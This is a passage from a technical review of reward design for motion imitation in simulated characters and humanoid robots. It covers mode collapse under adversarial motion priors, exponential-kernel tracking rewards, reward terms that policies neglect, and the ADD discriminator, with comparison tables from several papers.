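The last kind, real motion paired with the wrong code, matters most for preventing collapse. The discriminator is trained to give a walking clip from the dataset a low score when it is paired with the code for running, so it can learn to reject walking in place of running before the policy produces it.

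With AMP's reward formula, the walk-only policy in the earlier example would earn 0.75 when the code specifies walking and 0 when it specifies running. Its average would be 0.375, compared with 0.56 under ordinary AMP. The policy therefore loses about twice as much style reward by ignoring the running clips as it would under ordinary AMP, although a large enough task reward can still outweigh the loss. Juravsky and colleagues warn that if the task weight is too high, the policy may ignore the skill command.

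They trained a character with a sword and shield on 131 clips totaling about nine minutes. To measure coverage, they gave the policy a clip's caption, recorded ten seconds of its motion, and counted the frames in the clip that fell within a set distance of at least one recorded state. They repeated the count for a range of distances. The policy covered more of the data with their learned codes than with codes taken directly from CLIP, a general-purpose model of text and images. They used this measure only to compare kinds of code, so it doesn't show how much their method improves on AMP or *ASE*.

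The measure can also overstate coverage because it ignores the order of the frames. A character that performed a sword swing backward could pass through every pose and cover much of the clip. Coverage also doesn't guarantee that a user can call up a skill. The trained character slashed to the right on the command "right slash" but to the left on "right slash with sword".

### A separate discriminator for each skill

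When the clips have labels, engineers can train one discriminator per label, as *SkillX* does for soccer skills such as trapping, dribbling and shooting. Each discriminator compares only the clips of one skill with the policy's motion when it is commanded to perform that skill. The shooting discriminator therefore gives no reward for good dribbling unless the motion resembles a shot. While the command changes from one skill to the next, the program blends the two style rewards in proportion.

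*SkillX* tested a simulated robot on two sequences, with 1,000 trials of each. The medium sequence was dribbling and then shooting, and the hard one was trapping the ball, dribbling to three points and shooting. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole sequence.

| Version | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| AMP with one discriminator | 51.0% | 27.4% |
| AMP with a recoverable skill code | 11.2% | 0.0% |
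| Full *SkillX* | 88.0% | 81.7% |
| *SkillX* with one shared discriminator | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| *SkillX* with one shared critic | 82.5% | 65.0% |

Most of the large advantage over AMP comes from parts of the system other than the multiple discriminators. Going back to a single discriminator lowered success by 8.5 percentage points on the medium sequence and by 2.4 points on the hard one, and the second difference is small enough to be chance. Sharing the critic, a network that predicts future reward during training, lowered success on the hard sequence much more. Replacing the network that summarizes recent observations with a plain stack of them also lowered it much more, to 20.0%.

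The second row of the table shows a poor result for recoverable codes, but the researchers built that version as a baseline, and one tuned by the method's inventors might have done better. All the figures also measure success at soccer rather than variety of movement, so a robot could complete the sequence using the same kick every time.

### Terrain and posture as labels

Some recent systems take the label from the robot's situation rather than from a skill command. *T-GMP* (Guo, Hu et al., 2026) trained a humanoid to cross eight kinds of terrain, including stairs, slopes, gaps and narrow beams. People in the reference recordings spread their arms on the beam and lowered their bodies on the stairs. An ordinary discriminator can reward any of these styles on any terrain.

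Guo and colleagues trained a separate expert policy on each terrain and collected about 30 minutes of its motion, together with maps of the ground ahead. They used this data to train a generator that produces suitable motion for a given map. The final policy's discriminator compares the robot's transitions with generated ones and also receives the map, so spreading the arms can score well on a beam and badly on flat ground.

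They also trained one version without the discriminator's map input, and another that kept the input but drew its reference motion at random from all terrains. The table shows the three terrains where removing the map input did the most harm.

| Version | Beam | Stage (0.3 m high) | Stairs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | 86.7% | 90.3% | 82.6% |
| Full *T-GMP* | 96.9% | 96.1% | 93.8% |
| No map input to the discriminator | 81.4% | 89.1% | 82.4% |
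| References from random terrains | 78.5% | 91.8% | 84.4% |

Without the map input, the system did no better than AMP on these terrains. On the other four terrains, removing it lowered success by less than 2.5 percentage points. The last row shows that a label helps only if the reference motion matches it. With random pairing, the map gave no information about which style was appropriate, and the robot mixed styles incoherently.

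Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors*, use the tilt of the body as the label. When a Unitree G1 tilts past a threshold, its motion goes to a discriminator trained on a clip of someone getting up. Otherwise it goes to a second discriminator, which covers walking and running and also receives the commanded speed. (The paper gives the threshold as about 37°, but its formula works out to about 66°.)

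For the second discriminator, the program draws reference motion from one walking clip and one running clip. It nearly always draws from the walking clip at low commanded speeds and from the running clip at the top speed. At half the top speed it draws equally from both, as in the earlier example. The policy can settle on either gait at that speed, and neither clip contains a gait in between.

The real robot got up from lying on its front and on its back, then walked and ran, using one policy and only three reference clips. Lu and colleagues present this as a demonstration and do not compare it with a single discriminator, so it is unknown how much splitting the discriminator contributed.

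### Learning which clips suit the situation

Choosing labels by hand is hard when the right motion depends on several things, such as the distance and direction of a target. The adapter in *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* instead learns during training which clips suit each situation.

The program looks for moments when the policy earned more reward than expected. It trains one network to encode the situation at each of these moments and another to encode the motion, so that the two codes are similar. It can then compare the code for any situation with the code for each reference motion and give more weight to the closest matches. The adapter trains on these weighted references and adds a correction to the discriminator's score. The original discriminator continues to train on the whole dataset.

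Early in training on a target-reaching task, the weights were highest for walking in every situation. By the end, they were highest for walking when the target was nearby and straight ahead, and for fast running when it was distant. Task performance improved over AMP on all five tasks tested. For example, the return rose from 408 to 467 for reaching a target and from 319 to 456 for dribbling a ball.

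Ablations on two of the tasks suggest that the learned weights explain only part of the improvement. Each figure gives the average return over three training runs and the variation between them.

| Version | Dribbling | Dodging a ball |
|---|---|---|
| AMP | 319 ± 10 | 424 ± 2 |
| Adapter with equal weights | 441 ± 30 | 430 ± 29 |
| Adapter with shuffled weights | 453 ± 7 | 434 ± 47 |
| Full method | 456 ± 5 | 458 ± 12 |

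Shuffled weights did almost as well as learned ones on dribbling, although training took longer to reach a good level. Most of the gain on that task must therefore come from the adapter itself, which receives information about the situation. Learned weights appear to matter more for dodging, but the results with shuffled weights varied too much for three runs to confirm this.

The paper also tests what happens when one kind of motion dominates the dataset, by duplicating every walking clip up to 100 times and leaving the other clips alone. In the walking and running example, 100-fold duplication would make walking about 99% of the data. An ideal discriminator would give a walk-only policy a reward of 0.75 per step and a balanced policy only 0.46, because it rewards matching the frequencies in the data rather than covering every skill.

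AMP's return for reaching a target fell by 11.5%, from 408 to 361, when the walking clips appeared 20 or 100 times in the dataset. With the context-aware prior, the largest fall was 2.8%, from 467 to 454. These figures show that the adapted reward depends less on how many copies of each clip the dataset contains. They measure task performance, so they do not show how much less the AMP character ran.

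This method may be less able to help a policy that has already collapsed. The program learns which motions are useful from the policy's own successes, and a policy that never runs provides no successful examples of running. A second training term keeps the situation codes close to real reference clips, but it does not favor one clip over another. According to the paper, poor exploration can mislead the method, and the method cannot supply a behavior missing from the dataset.

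### Collapse within a label

Li and colleagues observe that conditioning on motion classes confines collapse to each class but does not remove it. If the "walking" label covers equal amounts of strolling and marching, a policy that only strolls earns 0.56 per step under that label and a balanced one earns 0.75, as before. Finer labels limit how much motion the policy can drop. With one code per clip, as in *PADL*, it can at worst drop part of a clip, such as by holding one pose.

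Guo and colleagues' results show how easily a measurement can miss this collapse. Their measure of how well a policy's motions separate by terrain rises when motions on the same terrain are alike and motions on different terrains are not. *T-GMP* scored 0.127 and AMP 0.095. But a policy that used a single rigid gait for each terrain could score higher still, so collapse within a label can raise the score. The version with randomly paired references scored highest, at 0.168, even though its styles were incoherent.

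They also compared short stretches of each policy's motion with the human recordings for the same terrain. This test is more informative because a policy that reproduced only part of the human variety would tend to differ more from the recordings. *T-GMP* was closest to the recordings on every terrain, which is some evidence against severe collapse within its labels, at least relative to the other versions.

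Using every clip is not always desirable, though. A character should use its clips of getting up only after a fall, and a robot told to walk slowly has no need to run. The context-aware prior is designed to reduce the influence of unsuitable clips. Peng and colleagues object more narrowly to a policy that ignores a behavior that would have served the task better. Counting the clips used cannot distinguish this failure from a sensible choice, but counting them for each situation can come closer. For example, an engineer could check whether the character runs to distant targets, and ignore that it never runs to near ones.

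Some clips may also be missing because the body cannot perform them. A discriminator that receives the clip's code will continue to give little reward for such a clip. Before treating a missing clip as collapse, an engineer can train a separate policy on that clip alone. If that policy succeeds, the body can perform the motion, and the shared policy has either found a behavior that gets more reward or never learned the skill.

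## Exponential-kernel tracking rewards and the terms a policy neglects

A tracking reward specifies which frame the body should match, so a policy usually can't skip a whole clip without losing reward. It can still neglect part of the pose, because the reward is a sum of several scores, and a policy that does badly on one still earns reward from the others.

### The DeepMimic formula

In *DeepMimic*, Peng and colleagues add four scores at every step:

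imitation reward = 0.65 × pose + 0.1 × velocity + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.1 × center of mass

Each score is an exponential kernel:

score = exp(−k × Σ error²)

The sum runs over the joints, or over the two hands and two feet. A perfect match scores 1, and the score falls toward 0 as the errors grow. The constant k sets how quickly it falls.

| Score | What it compares | Weight | k | Error with the steepest slope |
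|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | Rotation of each joint | 0.65 | 2 | 0.5 rad (29°) |
| Velocity | Turning speed of each joint | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 rad/s |
| Hands and feet | Position in the world | 0.15 | 40 | 0.11 m |
| Center of mass | Position | 0.1 | 10 | 0.22 m |

No score can fall below 0, so a policy that neglects one loses at most that score's weight. A policy that ignores velocity, for example, loses at most 0.1 out of 1.

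A body that matches every pose on time must also roughly match the speeds, which limits this kind of neglect, but it can still tremble. Suppose all 12 joints of the humanoid shake by 0.02 rad, about one degree, ten times a second and out of step with one another. The velocity score drops to about 0.4, which lowers the total reward by 0.06, while the pose error lowers it by only 0.003. The character would visibly shake and still earn well over 90% of the reward.

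A policy can also keep most of its reward despite larger faults. For example, a body might walk perfectly except that it holds one arm still, while in the clip that arm swings 0.4 rad forward and back. With an arm 0.6 m long and a walking cycle of 1.26 seconds, the policy loses about 0.09 on pose, 0.09 on hands and feet, and 0.02 on velocity, so it still earns about 0.8 per step.

The total reward alone does not show which part is wrong. A reward of 0.9 could come from a body with a velocity score of zero and perfect scores on everything else, or from one whose only pose error is a single joint that is off by 17°.

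### Where the kernel guides learning

Like a discriminator's score, a tracking score guides learning only where a small change in the error changes it noticeably. For a single error e, the steepness of the kernel is

2k e × exp(−k e²)

The first factor grows with the error and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − 2k e² = 0, so the slope is steepest at

e = 1/√(2k)

This is 0.5 rad for pose (k = 2) and 0.11 m for hands and feet (k = 40). The table shows one hand moving away from its target while the other hand and the feet stay on theirs.

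| Distance from target | Score | Slope, as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m | 0.996 | 15% |
| 0.05 m | 0.90 | 67% |
| 0.11 m | 0.62 | 100% |
| 0.2 m | 0.20 | 60% |
| 0.3 m | 0.03 | 12% |
| 0.5 m | 0.00005 | 0.03% |

When the hand is 0.3 m from its target, it earns almost none of the score, and moving it a centimeter closer adds very little. At 0.5 m almost no signal remains. The reward also flattens close to the target, where the last centimeter of error lowers the score by less than half a percent.

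Because the scores overlap, the policy can correct a misplaced hand by following the pose score, provided the other joints are roughly right. If a wrong shoulder angle puts the hand 0.3 m off, the shoulder error is about 0.5 rad, where the pose score is steepest. At 0.5 m, the slope is still about 65% of its peak.

### How one joint mutes the others

That proviso matters because the kernel adds all the errors before taking the exponential. The exponential of a sum is a product:

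exp(−k (e₁² + e₂² + …)) = exp(−k e₁²) × exp(−k e₂²) × …

One factor near zero therefore makes the whole score nearly zero. Suppose the clip shows a straight arm, but the policy bends the elbow by 1.5 rad, nearly a right angle. The elbow's factor is 0.011, so any improvement in another joint raises the score by only about a ninetieth as much as it would if the elbow matched the clip.

Averaging the errors instead of adding them reduces the muting but also makes each joint count for less. The next table shows how much reward the policy gains by correcting a knee that is 0.3 rad off, using k = 2, the pose weight of 0.65 and 12 joints.

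| Method | Gain if the elbow is right | Gain if the elbow is 1.5 rad off |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the errors | 0.107 | 0.0012 |
| Averaging the errors | 0.0097 | 0.0066 |

With averaging, the bent elbow reduces the knee's signal by only about a third. But the bent elbow now lowers the reward by 0.20 instead of 0.64, so a policy has less incentive to correct it.

Averaging the errors over n joints with a constant of k is the same as summing them with a constant of k/n, so a designer can offset the averaging by raising k. *UniExo* (2026), which trains a muscle-driven simulated human, averages over 28 joints with a constant of 20. This is equivalent to summing with a constant of 0.71, about a third of the value in *DeepMimic*. With this constant, the same bent elbow would reduce the other joints' signal to a fifth. For body positions, *UniExo* averages over seven bodies with a constant of 200,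 equivalent to summing with about 29, which is much closer to *DeepMimic*'s 40.

Muting is worst early in training, when most joints have large errors at once. Peng and colleagues avoid much of it by starting episodes in poses taken from the reference clip, where the errors are close to zero.

### Small drifts at the top of the kernel

The flat top of the kernel causes a different fault, which Bora analyzes with a short proof. Bora trained a policy for a simulated humanoid that is 1.91 m tall and weighs 69 kg. The policy controls 11 joints, five in each leg and one that turns the waist, while separate controllers move the arms and neck. The single training run had four stages and took about 14 hours on one laptop, using 2,048 simulated copies of the humanoid.

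The proof concerns a reward for following a speed command, which has the same kernel as a tracking reward. The robot's command is to stand still, and v is the speed at which it creeps forward. Let g(v) stand for every other effect that creeping has on the reward. Stepping slightly forward, for example, may be easier than balancing on the spot. The total is

f(v) = exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v)

At v = 0 the kernel has zero slope, so the slope of the total reward equals the slope of g. If creeping brings any benefit proportional to speed, the total reward rises as the robot starts to move, so standing still is not the best policy. With Bora's setting of σ = 0.5 m/s, the kernel is still 0.85 at a drift of 0.2 m/s. A policy trained with this reward crept forward whenever the command was zero.

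The drift grows with the incentive. For a small incentive of slope s, the best speed is about s σ²/2. If creeping at 0.1 m/s gained the policy 0.05 reward per step from easier balancing, the slope would be 0.5 and the best speed about 0.06 m/s. More training would bring the policy closer to that speed, because the reward is highest there.

Bora subtracts a penalty proportional to speed, λ|v|, from the reward whenever the command is zero. Unlike the kernel, this penalty has a nonzero slope on either side of v = 0, so standing still becomes a local maximum as long as λ exceeds the slope of the incentive. With λ = 1.5, the measured drift was 0.01 to 0.04 m/s. Bora does not report the drift before the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

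The same reasoning applies to a hand or a knee. In *DeepMimic*, letting a hand sag by 1 cm reduces the total reward by 0.0006, so any modest gain elsewhere could offset the loss. An error of this size is usually harmless in a walking character but may matter more for a robot that has to press a button.

### Joints and positions outside the reward

If the reward leaves out a joint, the policy can hold that joint at its limit, as happened with Bora's robot. When training moved to rough terrain, Bora removed the penalty for turning the waist, because the settings came from another robot that turns with its hips. The trained policy then held the waist at its 45° limit on every step.

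If the reward has no term for a joint, incidental effects determine its position. For example, twisting the waist might shift the center of mass slightly or stiffen the body. If the benefit keeps growing as the joint turns, the best position is the joint's limit. A quadratic penalty around the neutral position can bring the best position back inside the range, although the joint may still settle slightly off center.

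The logged statistics did not reveal the problem. The policy with the twisted waist had an average reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8% of episodes, while the corrected policy had an average reward of 25.7 and fell in 5.3%. The two rewards contain different terms, so only the fall rates are directly comparable, and the twisted posture had the lower one. It was probably a true optimum of the reward Bora had written.

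Bora's final version rewards the policy for following a changing waist target, which is zero half the time and otherwise up to 40° to either side. An early policy trained with such a target held the body between 28° and 36° when the target was 34°.

Leaving a term out of the reward can also be sensible. *KinTwin* (2025), which fits biomechanical models to recorded human movement, does not penalize errors in pelvis height. The recorded and simulated floors may differ slightly in height, and a penalty would push the body to match the recorded floor. Leg angles and ground contact still largely determine the pelvis height, whereas nothing comparable constrained Bora's waist.

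Position along the ground is a harder case. In *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a general humanoid tracking policy mostly on motion reconstructed from video. They turned off the rewards for matching the pelvis's absolute position and orientation. The policy cannot directly measure where it is in the room, so it could not reliably correct such errors.

With this choice, some foot sliding barely lowers the reward. Suppose the legs move exactly as in a clip of walking at 1 m/s, but the body travels 0.1 m/s too fast, so the feet slide. All positions relative to the pelvis are still correct. The velocity scores fall by about 1% each, which lowers the total reward by well under 1%. The main protection is a rule that ends the episode when the pelvis is more than 0.25 m from the reference, which takes 2.5 seconds when the body is 0.1 m/s too fast.

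Under the formula in *DeepMimic*, the same slide puts both hands and both feet 0.1 m off target after one second. The score for hands and feet falls to 0.2, and the errors in hands, feet and center of mass together lower the total reward by 0.13. Comparing positions in world coordinates penalizes accumulated sliding, but also penalizes a body that recovers from a push and continues the motion correctly from a new position.

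### Other shapes for the error

The exponential kernel keeps each score between 0 and 1, so no single error can dominate the rest. Some designers give up this advantage for a better reward signal.

*KinTwin* subtracts the squared errors directly and adds a constant for staying alive, to keep the total mostly positive. The slope of a squared error grows with distance, so a hand half a meter off gets a stronger signal than one 10 cm off. Each error counts separately, so one badly tracked joint can't weaken the signal for the others. *KinTwin* cites earlier work in which squared errors gave more precise tracking than exponentials. Close to the target, though, a squared error is as flat as the kernel, so Bora's argument still applies.

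In *HuMBLE*, Zhang and colleagues combine two shapes. For each quantity the policy tracks, such as joint angles or torso speed, the reward is proportional to

5 × exp(−e/10) − e²

The exponential contains the unsquared error, so the reward has a slope of 0.5 at the target and a small incentive elsewhere can't shift the optimum. Far from the target, the squared-error term dominates, and the slope keeps increasing as the error grows.

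The error e is divided by how much that quantity varies over the clip. A neck that barely moves therefore has a tighter tolerance than a swinging knee, which makes it harder for a policy to neglect joints that move little. Zhang and colleagues set a minimum for this divisor because a nearly motionless clip would otherwise produce extreme values.

Because the reward has no lower bound, a constant survival reward keeps the policy from gaining by falling early. Zhang and colleagues do not compare their formula with an ordinary kernel, so the only evidence for its benefit is the mathematics and the quality of the robot's walking, which also depends on many other choices. They kept the ordinary squared kernel for following speed commands.

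### What current weights allow

A term's weight limits how much reward a policy can lose by neglecting it, and designers set these weights very differently. The next table shows how four systems divide the maximum tracking reward. The last row describes a controller that Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained in *Traceable Human-to-Humanoid Sign Language Benchmarking* to make a simulated Unitree G1 with two robotic hands reproduce Chinese Sign Language.

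| System | Share for velocities | Separate scores for hands or feet |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepMimic* | 10% | 15%, for hands and feet |
| *UniExo* | 10% | None |
| HoloMotion-1 | 50% | 25%, for torso, wrists and ankles |
| Sign-language controller | 6% | 8%, for wrist orientation and fingers |

A policy can track a quantity poorly even when it carries a large share of the reward, because the width of the kernel determines how much small errors lower the score. HoloMotion-1 gives half of its tracking reward to velocities, but an error of 0.1 m/s in every tracked part of the body lowers the linear-velocity score by only 1%. Its separate score for torso, wrists and ankles is much stricter. A 0.3 m error in one wrist lowers that score to 0.17, which reduces the reward by 1.7 out of a maximum of 8.1.

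The sign-language controller has the most detailed weights of the four.

| Part of the reward | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of 14 links | 3.00 | 33% |
| Joint angles of arms and waist | 1.75 | 19% |
| Position and orientation of one anchor link | 1.75 | 19% |
| Orientations of 14 links | 1.00 | 11% |
| Velocities of 14 links | 0.50 | 6% |
| Finger angles and speeds | 0.45 | 5% |
| Wrist orientation | 0.30 | 3% |
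| Leg joint angles | 0.25 | 3% |

The low weight on the legs makes sense, because a signer's legs carry no meaning and a robot balances more easily when it can shift them freely. But the fingers and wrists, which do carry meaning, together account for only 8% of the reward.

A policy that leaves the arm motionless, as in the earlier example, loses about 20% of the reward under *DeepMimic*'s formula. Under the sign-language weights it loses less than 3%, because that reward averages errors over many links and joints and tolerates larger errors.

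### Measurements of neglected hands, joints and speeds

Liu and colleagues measured each part of a sign separately, on 20 sentences with three training runs each. With their best reference motions and training schedule, the robot finished every sentence without falling. The table gives the share of frames in which each part was within tolerance.

| Part of the sign | Tolerance | Frames within tolerance |
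|---|---|---|
| Handshape | 0.30 rad, worst finger joint | 92% |
| Position of the hands relative to each other | 10 cm | 60% |
| Palm orientation | 0.50 rad, worse hand | 31% |
| Hand location relative to the torso | 10 cm, worse hand | 30% |

The policy tracked the fingers best, despite their small weight in the reward. It tracked hand location worst, even though link positions have the largest weight. A term's weight alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy will neglect it.

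The kernel's width explains part of this. The typical position error of the worse wrist was 13.4 cm. With 14 links in the average and a tolerance of 35 cm, one wrist that far off lowers the position score by about 1%, or 0.03 out of a total of 9. By contrast, a palm-orientation error of 39°, the typical value for the worse hand, removes about 90% of the wrist-orientation score if both wrists are equally wrong, but that score is only 3% of the total.

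How the policy commands the joints probably matters too. For the fingers and arms, each command starts from the angle in the clip, and the policy can correct it by at most 0.1 rad. The fingers are light, so they will follow these commands closely with little learning. An arm is heavier and may sag by more than the policy can correct, in which case part of the wrist error would remain whatever the weights were. Liu and colleagues do not test a larger correction or a narrower kernel, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

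One experiment tested whether learning to track the fingers makes the policy track the arms less accurately. Training the body and wrists first and adding the fingers later reduced the wrist error only from 14.0 to 13.4 cm, so competition from the fingers is unlikely to be the main cause of the error.

Other experiments remove a whole reward term. *X2-N* (2026), a humanoid that can switch between legs and wheels, learned to walk with and without a reward for imitating joint angles.

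| Walking speed | Joint error without the reward | Joint error with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 13.2° | 4.2° |
| 0.7 m/s | 20.5° | 6.2° |
| 1.0 m/s | 25.0° | 8.3° |

The new reward cut the joint error by about two thirds at every speed. It did not cover the body's orientation, however, and at the two higher speeds the policy gave up accuracy there to match the joints more closely, and the robot turned further off course.

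*RuN* (2025), which presents a system for humanoid walking and running, removed the rewards for joint position and joint velocity one at a time. Removing the position reward did the most damage and ruined the motion quality. This fits the usual practice of weighting positions more than velocities. It does not prove that velocities matter little, because a body that follows the right positions on time already gets most of the velocities right.

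A policy can also track velocity poorly because information is missing from its inputs. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) trained several versions of a policy for the Unitree G1 with the same reward, which included a joint-velocity term. Removing the clip's joint velocities from the policy's inputs raised the velocity error by 15% and the joint-position error by 8% on 1,024 test motions. An engineer who saw only the larger velocity error might have raised the weight of the velocity term instead of restoring the missing input.

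### When neglect earns the most

If the reward consists only of tracking scores, as in *DeepMimic*'s imitation reward, and the body can perform the clip exactly, perfect imitation earns the maximum reward. A policy that holds one arm still is therefore stuck in a local optimum. Raising the arm's weight in the reward may help by strengthening the learning signal.

Penalties and task rewards affect whether a policy gains by neglecting a tracking term. The sign-language controller subtracts 0.5 times the square of the speed at which the robot's base tips forward or sideways. Under its weights, holding one arm still loses about 0.24 per step. If that also prevented a tipping speed of 0.7 rad/s, it would save 0.245, so the robot would earn slightly more overall. Under *DeepMimic*'s weights, holding the arm still would have to gain 0.2 out of a maximum reward of 1 to make up for the loss, a much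 larger share than under the sign-language controller's weights.

An engineer can calculate the lost tracking reward directly from a copy of the clip with the arm frozen. The penalties depend on forces and balance, so comparing them requires a simulated body that can perform both versions.

If the body cannot perform the clip exactly, the weights and kernels determine which errors the best policy makes. A policy trained to copy an unbalanced pose might keep the arms accurate and take an extra step, or keep both feet in place and bend at the waist. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) reduces the weight of the tracking terms when the reference is unstable, which leaves the policy freer to keep its balance.

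## Replacing fixed weights: learned, adaptive and separated tracking terms

Weights and kernel widths that are fixed before training limit how much reward a policy can lose by neglecting part of a motion. Several newer methods combine the tracking errors differently, either to make the policy lose more reward for such neglect or to give it a clearer learning signal. These methods leave engineers with fewer weights to set by hand, but engineers still choose which errors to measure and how to scale them, and those choices can have the same effect as weights.

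### Sums, products and the worst joint

Suppose a reward scores the legs and arms separately. A policy that walks well but with stiff arms gets 0.9 for the legs and 0.1 for the arms. The table compares a sum with equal weights, a product, and a rule that counts only the lower score.

| Method | Legs 0.9, arms 0.1 | Both 0.5 | Gain from raising the arms to 0.2 | Gain from raising the legs to 1.0 |
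|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Lower score | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |

Improving the arms increases the product nine times as much as improving the legs does, while the sum gives the policy no incentive to prioritize the arms.

The product gives a weak learning signal early in training. If five scores all start at 0.1, raising one of them to 0.2 adds 0.02 to an equally weighted sum but only 0.00001 to the product. Bae and colleagues had this problem when they multiplied discriminator rewards to keep the policy from neglecting any body part.

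Multiplying exponential kernels also brings the weights back:

exp(−k₁e₁²) × exp(−k₂e₂²) = exp(−(k₁e₁² + k₂e₂²))

If k₁ is four times k₂, an error in the first quantity lowers the reward as much as an error twice as large in the second. A small k for the wrist therefore acts as a small weight.

Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025), in *ADD*, use a product reward as one of their baselines. It comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of benchmark tasks, and trains a two-legged walker to run:

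reward = standing score × (5 × speed score + 1) / 6

The walker cannot make up for a low standing score by moving fast. The movement factor never drops below 1/6, so a walker that can stand but not yet run still earns some reward. The standing score is a weighted sum, with three quarters for height and one quarter for an upright torso, so leaning can lose the policy at most a quarter of the reward.

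*KungfuAthleteBot* (2026), which trains humanoids on martial arts, includes a reward term based on the worst-tracked joint. As written, the term is the smallest cosine of any joint's angle error. A frozen elbow lowers it however well the other joints track. Improving any joint except the worst does not raise the term, so only the rest of the reward encourages better tracking in those joints.

### A discriminator with one positive example

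Zhang and colleagues' own method, the adversarial differential discriminator (ADD), trains a network to combine the errors. Each training round has four steps:

1. At every time step, the program subtracts the body's measurements from those of the reference frame. The differences form one long vector, which covers the root's position, rotation and velocities, and the position, rotation and velocity of each joint.
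2. The discriminator receives this vector and outputs D, the probability that it came from perfect tracking.
3. The policy earns a reward of −log(1 − D), which is high when the discriminator mistakes its errors for zero.
4. The program trains the discriminator to output 1 for a vector of zeros and 0 for the policy's error vectors, then updates the policy.

The discriminator's only positive example is the zero vector, because perfect tracking gives zero error on any clip. Unlike AMP, ADD compares the body with a particular frame, so a policy can't earn full reward by matching a different part of the clip.

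A simplified discriminator shows why the method emphasizes errors that remain large. Suppose it adds up the sizes of the errors with weights w:

log-odds of D = b − (w₁|e₁| + w₂|e₂| + …)

Training raises each weight in proportion to D × |e|, because weights on larger errors better separate the policy's vector from zero. If a penalty on the slope pulls each weight back in proportion to its size, the weights settle in proportion to the average of D × |e|. An elbow that is always 0.4 rad off then gets four times the weight of a knee that is always 0.1 rad off. Once the policy reduces the elbow's error to 0.1 rad, the two weights converge over the following rounds.

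Zhang and colleagues observed this shift in a curve-fitting experiment. A network learned to approximate cos(x^2.5) at 512 points between 0 and 4.3, and the error vector had one entry per point. The curve is smooth near zero and oscillates faster further out, where it is harder to fit. At first the discriminator weighted the points at random. As the network learned the easy part, the weights on the distant points grew because errors remained there.

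### The spike at zero

A policy never tracks perfectly, so an unrestricted discriminator can minimize its loss by outputting 1 for an error vector of zeros and 0 for everything else. The reward is then −log(1 − 0) = 0 for any nonzero error, whether the body is 1 cm off or lying on the floor.

A gradient penalty makes it harder for ADD's discriminator to learn a spike, with a high score at zero error and low scores everywhere else. AMP applies its penalty at the reference data. In ADD, the reference data is the single point of zero error, and a spike can be flat there, so a penalty at that point could miss it. ADD therefore applies its penalty at the policy's errors.

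Zhang and colleagues compared four versions on several motions. Without a penalty, tracking errors were much higher on every motion, and policies often failed to learn. Penalizing the slope only at the vector of zeros helped, but policies learned more slowly and tracked less accurately than when the slope was penalized at the policy's errors. Penalizing it in both places gave similar accuracy to penalizing it only at the policy's errors, and policies learned slightly faster.

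### ADD compared with DeepMimic and AMP

In *MimicKit*, an open-source framework for motion imitation, Peng (2025) compares the three methods on 11 clips. The figures are identical to those in the ADD paper, which Peng co-wrote, so they are not an independent test. Position error is the average distance from the reference across the root and the joints, with joint positions measured relative to the root. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and any spread shown is the variation between runs.

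| Clip | AMP position (m) | DeepMimic position (m) | ADD position (m) | DeepMimic joint speed (rad/s) | ADD joint speed (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.132 | 0.009 ± 0.001 | 0.009 ± 0.001 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Jog | 0.120 | 0.021 ± 0.000 | 0.024 ± 0.004 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Run | 0.163 | 0.013 ± 0.002 | 0.165 ± 0.017 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Crawl | 0.050 | 0.027 ± 0.000 | 0.028 ± 0.002 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
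| Getting up | 0.096 | 0.023 ± 0.001 | 0.022 ± 0.001 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Dance | 0.065 | 0.065 ± 0.029 | 0.028 ± 0.007 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Spin-kick | 0.064 | 0.078 ± 0.062 | 0.025 ± 0.000 | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| Cartwheel | 0.076 | 0.144 ± 0.153 | 0.017 ± 0.000 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Backflip | 0.267 | 0.111 ± 0.054 | 0.062 ± 0.001 | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| Roll | 0.141 | 0.115 ± 0.132 | 0.152 ± 0.005 | 0.99 | 1.33 |
| Side-flip | 0.387 | 0.138 ± 0.004 | 0.145 ± 0.006 | 1.12 | 1.35 |

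ADD and DeepMimic differ in position by at most 3 mm on the easier clips, except for running. ADD matches joint speeds better on nine of the 11 clips, which usually means less jitter.

ADD's largest gains over DeepMimic are on the cartwheel, spin-kick and backflip, where DeepMimic's averages combine good runs with failed ones. Zhang and colleagues report that half of DeepMimic's runs on the backflip and cartwheel got stuck in local optima. DeepMimic's reward can therefore produce a good cartwheel, but ADD does so reliably.

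This advantage may be smaller in ordinary use. To compare the rewards alone, both papers turned off the rule that ends an episode when the pose strays too far from the reference. Peng notes that tracking methods normally use this rule, and that it generally makes them much more accurate and consistent.

ADD also did better on a parkour clip called "double kong", in which the character vaults over boxes. Its position error was 0.030 m, compared with 0.223 m for DeepMimic, whose policies tripped and then ran in place. On about 90 minutes of varied motion from LAFAN1, a public motion-capture dataset, both methods had an error of 0.030 m, but each was trained only once.

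### Where ADD still neglects the motion

ADD fails most clearly at running, where its position error is more than 12 times DeepMimic's, although its joint speeds are closer to the reference. With about a dozen joints in the average, a root roughly 2 m out of place would produce this error even if the poses were nearly right. Zhang and colleagues confirm that ADD has trouble tracking the root's position. They suspect that the root has too few entries in the vector (only three) and that the gradient penalty keeps the discriminator from giving those entries much more weight than the others. ADD had a similar problem with a simulated Sony robot walking, where its error was 0.036 m, against 0.013 m for DeepMimic and 0.020 m for AMP.

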